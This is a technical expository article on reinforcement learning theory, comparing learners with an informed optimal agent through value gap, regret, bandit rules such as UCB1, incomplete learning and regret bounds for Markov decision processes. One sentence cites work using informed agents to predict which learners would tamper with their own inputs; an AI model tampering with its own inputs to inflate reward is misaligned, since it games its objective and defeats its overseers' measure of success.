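# The optimal non-learning agent as a benchmark for learning agents

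## The agent that knows its environment and how a learner is compared with it

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as their only measure of success. The optimal non-learning agent is a theoretical counterpart that knows the true description of its environment from the start and acts as well as that environment allows, so it has nothing to learn by experiment. Theorists score a learner by how far it falls short of this informed agent, and they predict what a learner will eventually do by working out what the informed agent does.

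A blackjack player who knows the rules and the make-up of the deck is an informed agent, and can find the best play by calculation, which computer scientists call planning. Driving in real traffic is different because nobody can write down the full probabilities in advance. For problems like this, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls the informed agent's policy "infeasible". The policy is still well defined, so it can serve as a benchmark even if no one can build an agent that follows it. However, there are several ways to compare a learner with this benchmark, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same learner.

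### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor or a built-in check on some goal supplies the reward. The history $h$ is the complete list of actions and percepts before step $t$. Given any possible history, a policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the next action. Given any history and action, an environment assigns probabilities to the next percept. The true environment is written $\mu$, and any candidate is written $\nu$.

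In this set-up, the environment's behavior may depend on the entire history of interaction, so the agent's action at step 3 can affect what happens at step 1,000. The set-up treats the agent and environment as separate systems that interact only through actions and percepts. This suits a chess program better than a robot, which is part of the world it acts on.

The learner does not know $\mu$. It has an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, a finite or countable set of candidates, and the theory assumes that $\mu$ is among them. Leike considers this a weak assumption if the class is large enough, such as the class of all environments that a computer could simulate.

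An agent that lives forever can collect an infinite total of reward, and infinite totals are useless for ranking policies. Theorists therefore weight the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, chosen so that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big),$$

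the expected future reward, weighted by the discount and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every future step gives a value of 1, and a steady reward of one half gives one half. The division by $\Gamma_t$ looks like bookkeeping, but the whole subject depends on it. As Hutter points out, without it the future value of every policy in every environment would shrink to zero with time. Any learner would then "converge" to the informed agent just by waiting.

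How far ahead does such an agent look? The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the discount's remaining weight. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ it is

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\},$$

and rewards beyond it can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ for a fixed number $\gamma$ below 1, the horizon never changes: with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 459 steps at any age. Under power discounting with $\gamma_t=t^{-2}$ it is about $99t$, so the agent looks further ahead the older it gets. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defend growing horizons with the observation that people, too, generally become less myopic with age.

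### One recursion, two agents

The informed agent's policy comes out of a calculation called expectimax. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest value that any policy can reach in $\mu$ after history $h$. Then

$$V^*_\mu(h) = \max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e \mid h a)\;\frac{\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1}V^*_\mu(h a e)}{\Gamma_t},$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. For each action the agent considers every percept that might follow. It adds the immediate reward to the best value attainable afterwards, averages over the percepts with their true probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. The "best value attainable afterwards" is the same calculation one step later. With a fixed last step, one starts there and works backwards; for an agent without a last step, one lets the end recede to infinity. Leike's assumptions of bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts guarantee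 that a best policy exists. The cost of computing it is another matter. Two actions and two percepts already give about a trillion possible histories over 20 steps, and the theory mostly ignores this.

Expectimax alternates between choosing an action and averaging over what the agent might see next, so the agent's later actions can depend on what it sees. Suppose a lamp is about to turn red or green with even odds, and the agent then earns 1 by pressing the button of the same colour. An agent that commits to a button beforehand earns one half on average. Expectimax picks a button for each colour and so finds the policy that always earns 1.

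The informed agent knows the true odds but not what will happen, so if $\mu$ contains a fair coin, the agent cannot predict the toss. It is non-learning in that its belief about which environment it is in never changes, but it still uses what it observes. An informed blackjack player, for example, watches the cards because the odds for the next one depend on those already dealt. The formula accounts for this by making $\mu$'s probabilities depend on the history.

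A learner has no $\mu$ to put into the formula. The Bayesian answer is to put in a weighted average of all the candidates. The learner begins with a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each environment in the class, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, taking the actions in $h$ as fixed. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ and the posterior weights are

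$$\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(h), \qquad w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

The mixture shifts weight toward environments that gave the actual percepts a higher probability. For example, suppose a slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and both possibilities have equal prior weight. Before the first pull, the mixture gives a payout a probability of 0.5. After one payout, the 80% possibility has a posterior weight of 0.8, and the mixture's probability of a second payout rises to 0.68.

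The Bayes-optimal learner differs from the informed agent only in running the expectimax recursion with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. It has no separate routine for exploring. Its calculation covers future histories in which the weights have shifted, so it values the information from an action only for the reward that information is expected to bring. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) called informed agents "optimal, non-learning" and used them to predict which learners would tamper with their own inputs.

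The two agents stand in a simple relation. For any fixed policy, the value in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate environments. For optimal values this becomes an inequality:

$$V^*_\xi(h) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h)\,V^*_\nu(h).$$

The right side is what the learner could expect if it were about to be told which environment is the true one. The left side is what it can expect without being told. The difference is how much the learner expects to lose by not knowing the environment. This loss can be large, and in some cases even a cleverer learner could not reduce it.

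### Value gap, regret and agreement of actions

One way to compare the two agents is to let the learner act for a while, stop the clock, and ask how much better an informed agent would do if it took over at that point. This is the value gap,

$$G_t = V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\pi}_\mu(h),$$

with both values computed from the history that the learner itself has produced. The informed agent inherits the learner's position, including any mess the learner has made. It plays no part in what came before.

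Regret starts the informed agent at the first step instead. After $m$ steps,

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big(\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big)-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big(\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big),$$

the expected reward that the learner has forgone against the best policy for those $m$ steps. Nobody expects this to be zero, since finding things out costs something. The usual demand is that regret grow more slowly than time, so that the average $R_m/m$ vanishes.

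Regret does not discount rewards, whereas the informed agent of the previous section does, so the best agent by discounted value can differ from the best by regret. For example, suppose an agent must make a single irrevocable choice between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing, and the second gives nothing once and then 1 at every later step. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.4$, the first button has a value of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The fully informed discounting agent therefore presses the first button and has a regret of $m-2$ after $m$ steps.

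A learner can also have low regret even though its value gap never converges to zero. Leike gives the example of a slot machine with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm at all other steps. Its regret is only 10 after a thousand steps and 20 after a million. But under geometric discounting, the value gap is at least $1-\gamma$ just before each bad pull, and the bad pulls continue forever. The opposite failure, where the value gap vanishes but regret is enormous, is more serious and occurs in the two-door example below.

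To predict a learner's behaviour, we need a third comparison, which is whether the learner takes the actions that the informed agent would take. A learner can match the informed agent's value without matching its actions. If two arms have the same expected reward, both are optimal, so the informed agent may always pull one while the learner always pulls the other. The value gap is then zero, although their actions never agree. The gap can also vanish in the limit without an exact tie. If one arm gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives $1/2-1/t$ at step $t$, a learner that always pulls the second arm has a gap that goes to zero, even though it takes the wrong action at every step.

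When one action is clearly best, a small value gap does imply that the learner usually takes it. Suppose every other action would lower the attainable value by at least $\delta$. A learner that takes one of those actions with probability $p$ then has a value gap of at least $p\delta$, so $p$ is at most $G_t/\delta$. With a gap of 0.01 and a margin of 0.2, the learner chooses differently from the informed agent at most 5% of the time. Without such a margin, the learner's value can converge to the informed agent's even if their actions continue to differ.

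Conversely, a learner that copies the informed agent's choices after every history from now on has a value gap of zero. Convergence of the actions themselves has also been proved for Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, cite a result by Ortega and Braun that the learner's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy. The proof needs a finite environment class and two technical assumptions that Leike and his co-authors consider "arguably quite strong".

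### What it means for the gap to vanish

The value gap is random because the learner's history depends on chance. "The gap goes to zero" can therefore mean several things, and results in this field differ in which of these they establish. In each case, the condition must hold in every environment of the class.

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | $G_t\to 0$ with probability 1 | On practically every run, the gap eventually stays as small as one likes |
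| Asymptotic optimality in mean | $\mathbb{E}(G_t)\to 0$ | At a late enough step, a large gap is improbable |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}G_k\to 0$ with probability 1 | On practically every run, large gaps take up a vanishing share of the time |

The strong form implies the other two. Lattimore and Hutter, who defined the strong and weak forms, say that in practice a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever, but less and less often. Hutter calls a policy "self-optimising" if its value converges to the informed agent's in every environment of the class.

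The learner that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on is weakly but not strongly optimal. Under geometric discounting, each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all gaps. There are only about $\log_2 m$ bad pulls in $m$ steps, so the average gap goes to zero. But the gap itself keeps jumping back up, and because the policy is deterministic, so does its expected gap.

A learner can converge in mean and still make bad pulls forever. Suppose a learner at the same machine begins a pair of bad pulls at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. After the first pull it is already committed to the second, so the gap at that point is at least $1-\gamma$. This is very unlikely at a late step, and the expected gap goes to zero. But because the sum $1/2+1/3+1/4+\dots$ diverges, the bad pairs keep recurring on almost every run, and the strong form of convergence fails.

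Convergence in mean does not imply the weak form either. Suppose time is divided into stretches that each run from one power of two to the next, and the learner independently wastes all of stretch $n$ with probability $1/n$. The probability that a given step is wasted goes to zero over time. But wasted stretches keep occurring, and each takes up half of the time elapsed by its end, so the running average of the gap keeps returning to about one half.

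### Two doors

Leike uses an example from Hutter that completely separates value gap from regret. An agent stands before two doors and must open one at the first step. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a reward of 0 at every step, and the agent can never go back. The environment class contains just two worlds, which are identical except that the good door is on the right in world 1 and on the left in world 2.

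Just before a learner in world 1 opens the left door, the informed agent's value is 1 and the learner's is 0, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. One step later both values are 0. The gap then stays at 0, because an informed agent in the learner's place could not use its knowledge to do any better. Regret, however, grows by 1 at every step and reaches $m$ after $m$ steps.

A reward of 0 behind the left door is impossible in world 2, so the learner's posterior weight on world 1 rises to 1 after a single percept, the same one that brings the loss. From the second step on, the learner believes exactly what the informed agent believes.

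Could a better learner avoid this? Let $p$ be the probability with which a policy opens the left door. The policy has seen nothing when it chooses, so $p$ is the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu_1)=p\,m, \qquad R_m(\pi,\mu_2)=(1-p)\,m,$$

and the two add up to $m$ whatever $p$ is. In at least one of the worlds, then, the average regret $R_m/m$ is one half or more, and it stays there however long the agent lives. A coin toss achieves one half in both. No policy achieves a vanishing average in both. Adding the option to wait would not help, since as long as the doors are shut the worlds look the same.

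A prior only shifts the loss from one world to another. If the Bayes-optimal learner gives world 1 a weight of 0.9, it opens the right door and expects a value of 0.9, while an agent about to be told which world is the true one could expect 1. The difference of 0.1 is the expected loss from ignorance in the inequality above. If world 2 is the true one, the learner's regret is $m$, even though it did the best that anyone with its beliefs could do. Leike concludes from the example that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable in the usual sense, because no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time.

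If we judge by the value gap, however, every policy passes. The gap is 0 from the second step on in both worlds, so all three conditions in the table hold for any policy, even one that simply opens the left door. Checking whether the learner's actions agree with the informed agent's doesn't help either, because once a door is open every action is equally good and the informed agent might take any of them.

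The room behind the bad door is a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and that offers little reward. Lattimore and Hutter concede that their definitions count an agent as optimal once it has walked into an inescapable "hell", and they think that any theory of learning in such environments will have this defect. Leike notes that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Regret does count the lost reward, but this penalizes the learner for a mistake that no policy could have been sure to avoid. The two measures conflict less under a condition called recoverability, which requires that past mistakes do not permanently lower the best value still attainable. The two-door example violates this condition because choosing the bad door at the first step lowers that value permanently.

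## Slot machines and worlds with finitely many states

A learner is easiest to compare with an informed agent when no mistake does lasting harm. The standard case is the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays random rewards from its own fixed distribution, and pulling an arm does not change what any arm pays later. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, consider clinical trials a worthier application. A doctor has several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long line of patients, and chooses each patient's treatment based on how earlier patients fared.

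In the slot machine problem, the informed agent knows the mean reward $p_j$ of every arm $j$, so it pulls the arm with the highest mean, $p^*$, in every round. If it took over from a learner after a thousand bad pulls, its value would still be $p^*$, because the best arm is still available. The value gap therefore can't vanish as it did in the two-door example, where it vanished only because the learner had ruined the informed agent's prospects along with its own.

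Regret also becomes simpler. If $N_j(m)$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm $j$ in $m$ rounds, then

$$R_m=\sum_j (p^*-p_j)\,\mathbb{E}\big(N_j(m)\big),$$

so to find a learner's regret we only need to know how often it pulls each inferior arm.

### What it costs to find the best arm

A learner that always pulls the left arm has no regret at all if the left arm happens to be the best. To exclude such lucky cases, Lai and Robbins consider only rules that do reasonably well whatever the arms pay. For every set of means, the rule's regret must grow more slowly than any power of $m$, even a small one such as $m^{0.01}$. They prove that every such rule satisfies

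$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}\frac{R_m}{\ln m}\;\ge\;\sum_{j:\,p_j<p^*}\frac{p^*-p_j}{I(p_j,p^*)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler information. For arms that pay either 1 or 0 it is

$$I(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which measures how much evidence an average pull of an arm that pays with probability $p$ provides against the hypothesis that it pays with probability $q$.

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Then $I(0.5,\,0.6)$ is about 0.0204, and the bound's leading term is $(0.1/0.0204)\ln m$, or about $4.9\ln m$. Over 10,000 rounds this comes to about 45 units. The informed agent earns about 6,000 in that time, so a very good learner falls short of it by less than 1%. The learner pulls the worse arm about 450 times and loses 0.1 on average each time.

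The learner can't stop checking the worse arm after, say, 50 pulls, because those pulls might have been unlucky. Consider a second world in which that arm pays slightly more than 0.6 and is therefore the best. Neglecting it there would add regret proportional to $m$, so a rule with low regret in the second world can neglect it only with a probability of about $1/m$. But the two worlds can produce the same records. A typical record of $k$ pulls of that arm is about $e^{kI}$ times as probable in the actual world as in the second. If $k$ is well below $\ln m/I$, this factor is well below $m$, so records that lead to neglect must be improbable in the actual world too. The learner therefore almost always pulls the worse arm at least about $\ln m/I$ times.

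This argument requires a second world in which the arm that is worse in the first world is best by a small margin. Lai and Robbins assume that the possible means lie close enough together for such a world to exist. The argument also describes the limit as the number of rounds grows with the arms held fixed, so 45 is a guide to what a good rule loses, but the loss by round 10,000 may differ.

Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) prove that for any rule and any fixed number of rounds, there is a pair of arms on which the rule does barely better than random guessing. However, such arms can be so similar that the choice hardly matters. With average payouts of 0.600 and 0.599, guessing earns on average only 5 units less over 10,000 rounds than always choosing the better arm. The largest losses occur when the arms differ enough to matter but are still hard to distinguish. For such cases, Leike and colleagues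 cite a worst-case lower bound on the loss that grows like $\sqrt{Km}$ for $K$ arms and $m$ rounds, which is much faster than a logarithm.

### Giving each arm the benefit of the doubt

Lai and Robbins also found rules that attain their bound in the limit. These rules compute an upper confidence bound for each arm, a figure that the arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed given its record so far. Each rule usually pulls the arm with the best average among those it has tried often. It also considers the arms in turn, and pulls an apparently worse one if that arm's upper confidence bound is at least as high as that best average.

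A simpler version came later. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule called UCB1, which first pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score

$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_j$ the number of times the learner has pulled it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. At round 10,000 it is 0.43 for an arm with 100 pulls and 0.06 for an arm with 5,000. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus, while the bonus of a neglected arm slowly grows until the learner tries it again.

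To see why the regret is logarithmic, let $\Delta_j=p^*-p_j$ be the shortfall of arm $j$. After $8\ln m/\Delta_j^2$ pulls of this arm, its bonus is at most $\Delta_j/2$. If its average is then no more than one bonus above its true mean, its score is at most $p_j+\Delta_j$, which equals $p^*$. The best arm's score is at least $p^*$ unless its average is more than one bonus too low. So UCB1 makes further pulls of arm $j$ only when one of the two averages is off by more than its bonus. For given numbers of pulls, the probability of each such error at round $t$ is at most $t^{-4}$. All the errors together add fewer than five expected pulls, however long the learner runs. This gives

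$$R_m\;\le\;\sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0}\frac{8\ln m}{\Delta_j}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_j\Delta_j .$$

Unlike the theorem of Lai and Robbins, this holds at every $m$ and for any rewards between 0 and 1, but the constant is much larger. With payouts of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is about 737 units after 10,000 rounds, sixteen times the 45 above. Choosing an arm by coin toss in each round would lose only 500, and the guarantee is no better than that strategy until about round 15,500. UCB1 may do far better than its guarantee. In nearly all their 100,000-round simulations, Auer and his co-authors got better results than UCB1's from a variant that accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

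Exploring at a constant rate doesn't work in the long run. Suppose a learner already knows which arm looks best but still picks an arm at random in 10% of rounds. On the same machine, it pulls the worse arm 5% of the time and loses 0.005 per round on average. That adds up to 50 units in 10,000 rounds and 5,000 in a million, whereas $4.9\ln m$ is only 68 at a million rounds.

Although its regret is low, UCB1 is only weakly asymptotically optimal, like the learner that pulls a bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It pulls worse arms less and less often but never stops, and under geometric discounting each pull of a worse arm $j$ puts UCB1's value at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta_j$ below the optimal value at that step.

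### An arm that the learner never tries

Unlike UCB1, a Bayes-optimal learner uses a prior and takes the discount into account, and no agent has a higher expected discounted reward under that prior. However, its performance may never approach the informed agent's, even on a two-armed machine with deterministic payouts.

Suppose the learner knows that a safe arm pays 0.6 in every round. An untried arm pays either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the learner gives a prior probability of 0.3 to its paying 1. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.5$. A single pull of the untried arm would reveal which amount it pays.

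If the untried arm is good, a learner that tries it keeps pulling it and gets a value of 1. If the arm is bad, the learner earns nothing in the first round and returns to the safe arm from the second round on, for a value of $0.5\times 0.6=0.3$. The value of trying is therefore

$$0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.3=0.51,$$

while staying with the safe arm is worth 0.6. The learner stays. Pulling the safe arm tells it nothing about the other one, so in the next round it has the same beliefs and faces the same choice. Trying later would be no better than trying now. It stays with the safe arm forever.

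If the untried arm is good, the informed agent's value is 1 and the learner's is 0.6. The value gap is 0.4 in every round, and regret grows by 0.4 per round. All three kinds of asymptotic optimality fail, even though there is no trap and the learner could close the gap at any time by pulling the other arm once. A policy that tries that arm in the first round and then keeps whichever arm is better has a gap of zero from the second round on in both worlds, and its total regret never exceeds 0.6.

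The Bayes-optimal learner is acting correctly by the measure it maximises. With $\gamma=0.5$, all the rounds after the seventh together carry less than 1% of the weight, so gaining 0.4 per round forever is worth little more than gaining it for seven rounds. Regret weights all rounds equally, and by that measure the learner does very badly.

A more patient learner would try the arm. For a general discount factor, trying is worth $0.3+0.7\times 0.6\,\gamma$, which exceeds 0.6 when $\gamma$ is above $0.3/0.42$, or about 0.71. But no amount of patience short of $\gamma=1$ is enough for every prior. If the prior probability of a good arm is $p$, the learner tries it only when

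$$p>\frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ the threshold is 0.43, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it is still about 0.015. A learner that assigns a probability of 1% to the arm being good won't try it even at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Incomplete learning

Economists studied this problem in pricing, where a seller must find out how demand depends on price by charging prices and seeing who buys. Rothschild asked in 1974 whether a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy is certain to learn the true demand eventually, as *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts. He let the seller choose from a finite set of prices, which makes each price an arm of a bandit, and showed that in general the seller is not certain to learn it. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) traces incomplete learning to the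 discounting of future rewards in a general model of learning by experiment.

A learner can miss the better arm even if it experiments, because it can give up too early. Suppose the safe arm still pays 0.6, and the uncertain arm now pays 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely under the prior. With $\gamma=0.9$ the optimal policy is to pull the uncertain arm until its failures first outnumber its successes, which can happen on the first pull, and then to switch permanently to the safe arm. If the uncertain arm is really the good one, the learner still abandons it with probability 1 in 4. It then gets no more evidence about that arm, so it never discovers its mistake and its value gap stays at 0.2. With $\gamma=0.99$ it switches only when failures outnumber successes by three, and the chance of abandoning the better arm falls to 1 in 64.

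Even a 1 in 64 chance makes expected regret grow in proportion to time. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, state the general result for independent arms. If the decision maker discounts the future at all, her optimal policy has a positive probability of settling on an inferior arm, so its expected regret is infinite in the long run. They also show, for a related problem in which she chooses sets of tools, that the value of the optimal policy approaches that of a "clairvoyant", their word for the informed agent, as the discount factor approaches 1. The two results are compatible because the risk of settling on an inferior arm shrinks as the learner becomes more patient, but remains positive for any fixed discount factor below 1.

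Francetich and Kreps conclude from this that people who discount should be wary of rules designed for low regret. In their simulations with discounted rewards, upper-confidence rules and other methods that do very well in the long run could do worse than rules that take more account of the trade-off between exploring and earning now. The untried arm is an extreme example of the same conflict. At $\gamma=0.5$, trying it keeps regret bounded but lowers the learner's expected value from 0.6 to 0.51.

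Incomplete learning also depends on the learner having a choice that gives it no information. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis study arms whose mean rewards all depend on a single unknown number, each in its own known way, so pulling any arm provides evidence about all of them. In this class, the optimal discounted policy settles on the best arm with probability 1, and so does a greedy policy that never deliberately experiments. If there is also an arm whose mean reward doesn't depend on the unknown number, both policies can settle permanently on that arm when it isn't the best.

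In pricing, a single uninformative price can have the same effect. In an example from Harrison and his co-authors, the probability of a sale at price $x$ is either $1.4-0.9x$ or $0.8-0.3x$. The two lines cross at a price of 1, where half of the customers buy in either case. A seller who gives the second line a probability of exactly 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer charges 1. Sales at that price can't change the seller's beliefs, so the price stays at 1 forever. The seller's expected revenue is then 0.50 per customer. A seller who knew the true line would earn 0.54 by charging 0.78 on the first line, or 0.53 by charging 1.33 on the second. Harrison and his co-authors show that two modified versions of this policy keep the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins, because with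 only two possible demand lines there isn't always another world slightly different from the true one.

### Scoring language models against the best arm

Researchers now use bandits to test how well language models explore. They describe the arms in a prompt, let the model choose, report the reward and repeat. Because they set the payouts, they know the informed agent's score exactly. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) divides a model's regret by the regret of always pulling the worst arm, so 0 is the informed agent's score and 1 is the worst possible. On the machine with payouts of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that chooses arms at random would score 0.5 on this scale, and the regret of 45 units from the Lai and Robbins bound would be 0.045 after 10,000 rounds.

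*TextBandit* (2025) measured the cumulative regret of four models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on slot machines with two to five arms. Qwen3-4B quickly reduced its losses and did especially well with two arms. The larger Qwen3-8B had high regret throughout, which *TextBandit* attributes to "overthinking", and Phi-2 showed little sign of learning from its results. All four models had the least regret with four arms and the most with five. The number of arms alone is unlikely to explain this, so the payouts of the particular machines probably mattered too. The models are small, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

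Total regret also can't always distinguish a model that explores for too long from one that abandons the best arm early. Both may have the same regret after 100 rounds, but only the second will keep losing at the same rate. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which compares Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B with upper-confidence and other standard rules, therefore also reports the share of runs in which the model never pulls the best arm in the second half. This is a practical test for incomplete learning, although a finite run can't show that a model would never have returned to that arm.

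### Worlds with states

A finite Markov decision process extends the bandit by letting the agent's actions change the situation it is in. At each step, the environment is in one of $S$ states, which the agent can see, and the agent chooses one of $A$ actions. The current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next reward and the next state. A bandit is the special case with a single state.

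The informed agent knows all these probabilities, so it can work out the best action in each state. A fixed table with one action per state is enough to maximise its long-run average reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million such tables. A learner could treat each table as an arm of a bandit, but this would waste information, because what it learns about a state while following one table also holds under the others.

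Regret depends most on whether the learner can get back from wherever it ends up. A process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a finite process is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

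Suppose a delivery robot works on two floors connected by a lift. It earns 0.2 per step on the ground floor and 0.8 per step upstairs. Each time it calls the lift, it has a 10% chance of changing floors in that step, so a change takes 10 steps on average and the diameter $D$ is 10. An informed robot earns 0.8 per step in the long run wherever it starts, and starting on the ground floor loses it only about 6 units in total. In any communicating process, the agent can recover from a single mistake with a loss of at most about $D$ units, because it can always travel back and loses at most 1 unit per step on the way.

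Ergodicity is a stronger condition, which requires that the agent keep visiting every state whatever policy it follows. The robot's world is communicating but not ergodic, since a robot that never calls the lift never sees the other floor. A learner in an ergodic world eventually gets evidence about every state without trying, while in a world that is only communicating it can get that evidence by looking for it. If the lift only went down, the world would be neither ergodic nor communicating. Its diameter would be infinite, and a robot that took the lift by mistake could never undo the mistake, like the agent that opens the wrong door.

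### Regret bounds for communicating worlds

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer extended the upper-confidence idea to communicating processes in 2010 with an algorithm called UCRL2. The learner keeps a set of all the processes that are still plausible given its data. It finds the one whose best policy would earn the most, and follows that policy for a period called an episode before recalculating. The learner does well if the real process is as rewarding as the one it chose, and otherwise collects data showing that the choice was too optimistic.

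The algorithm doesn't need to know the diameter, as *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out, but its regret depends on it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $m$ steps satisfies

$$R_m\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,m\,\ln(m/\delta)}.$$

Here the benchmark is $m$ times the informed agent's long-run average reward. In a communicating process, this total differs by at most about $D$ from what the best policy for those $m$ steps would earn.

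The right side grows more slowly than $m$, so the average regret per step goes to zero in every communicating world. But the bound is uninformative until $m$ is very large. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, the diameter is 10, and $\delta=0.05$. After a billion steps the bound is slightly more than a billion units, which tells us nothing because no learner can lose more than 1 unit per step. After a trillion steps it is about 38 billion units, or 0.038 per step.

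Some of this is slack in the proof. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{D\,\Gamma S A\,m}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a version of the algorithm that estimates its uncertainty more precisely. Here $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Leike and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAm}$, so the improved bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ and some logarithms of the best possible.

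In a fixed world, UCRL2's regret can eventually grow more slowly than a square root. If the best policy's average reward exceeds that of the next best by a margin $g$, the regret grows in the long run like $D^2S^2A\,\ln m/g$. This growth is logarithmic, as in a bandit, but the constant also depends on how long it takes to move between states. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) compares this result with newer bounds.

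Trouble can arise even without a trap if the learner doesn't know whether some state is reachable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a family of worlds that differ only in a probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the best policy averages 1 per step and the diameter is $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the better region is out of reach and the best possible average is one half. A learner that has failed to get there a thousand times can't tell whether $\varepsilon$ is zero or one in a million. To have low regret if $\varepsilon$ is positive, it must keep trying often enough, but these attempts reduce its reward if $\varepsilon$ is zero. The paper proves that without further prior knowledge an efficient learner can't achieve logarithmic regret when the diameter is infinite. In experiments, the regret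 of the paper's algorithm for this case grew like $\sqrt{m}$, so the average loss still goes to zero.

### Counting bad steps instead

PAC bounds ("probably approximately correct") use the value gap to judge a learner in a finite world. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and count the steps at which the learner is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal from its current state:

$$C_\varepsilon=\#\{t : G_t>\varepsilon\}.$$

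A PAC bound is an upper limit on this count that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is computed in advance from the size of the world, the discount, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It does not limit when the bad steps occur.

Regret can keep growing while this count stays small. In the two-door example, opening the wrong door adds 1 to the regret at every step but at most 1 to the count in total. A PAC bound therefore doesn't require the communicating condition, but it also doesn't guarantee that the learner avoids traps.

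The count also excludes value gaps below the tolerance, however long they last. On the machine with payouts of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that always pulls the worse arm has a constant value gap of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, its count is zero, although its regret after a million rounds is 100,000. The count can also be infinite when regret grows only logarithmically, as it does for UCB1. UCB1 pulls the worse arm infinitely often, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the value gap is at least 0.01 each time, so its count is infinite for a tolerance of 0.005.

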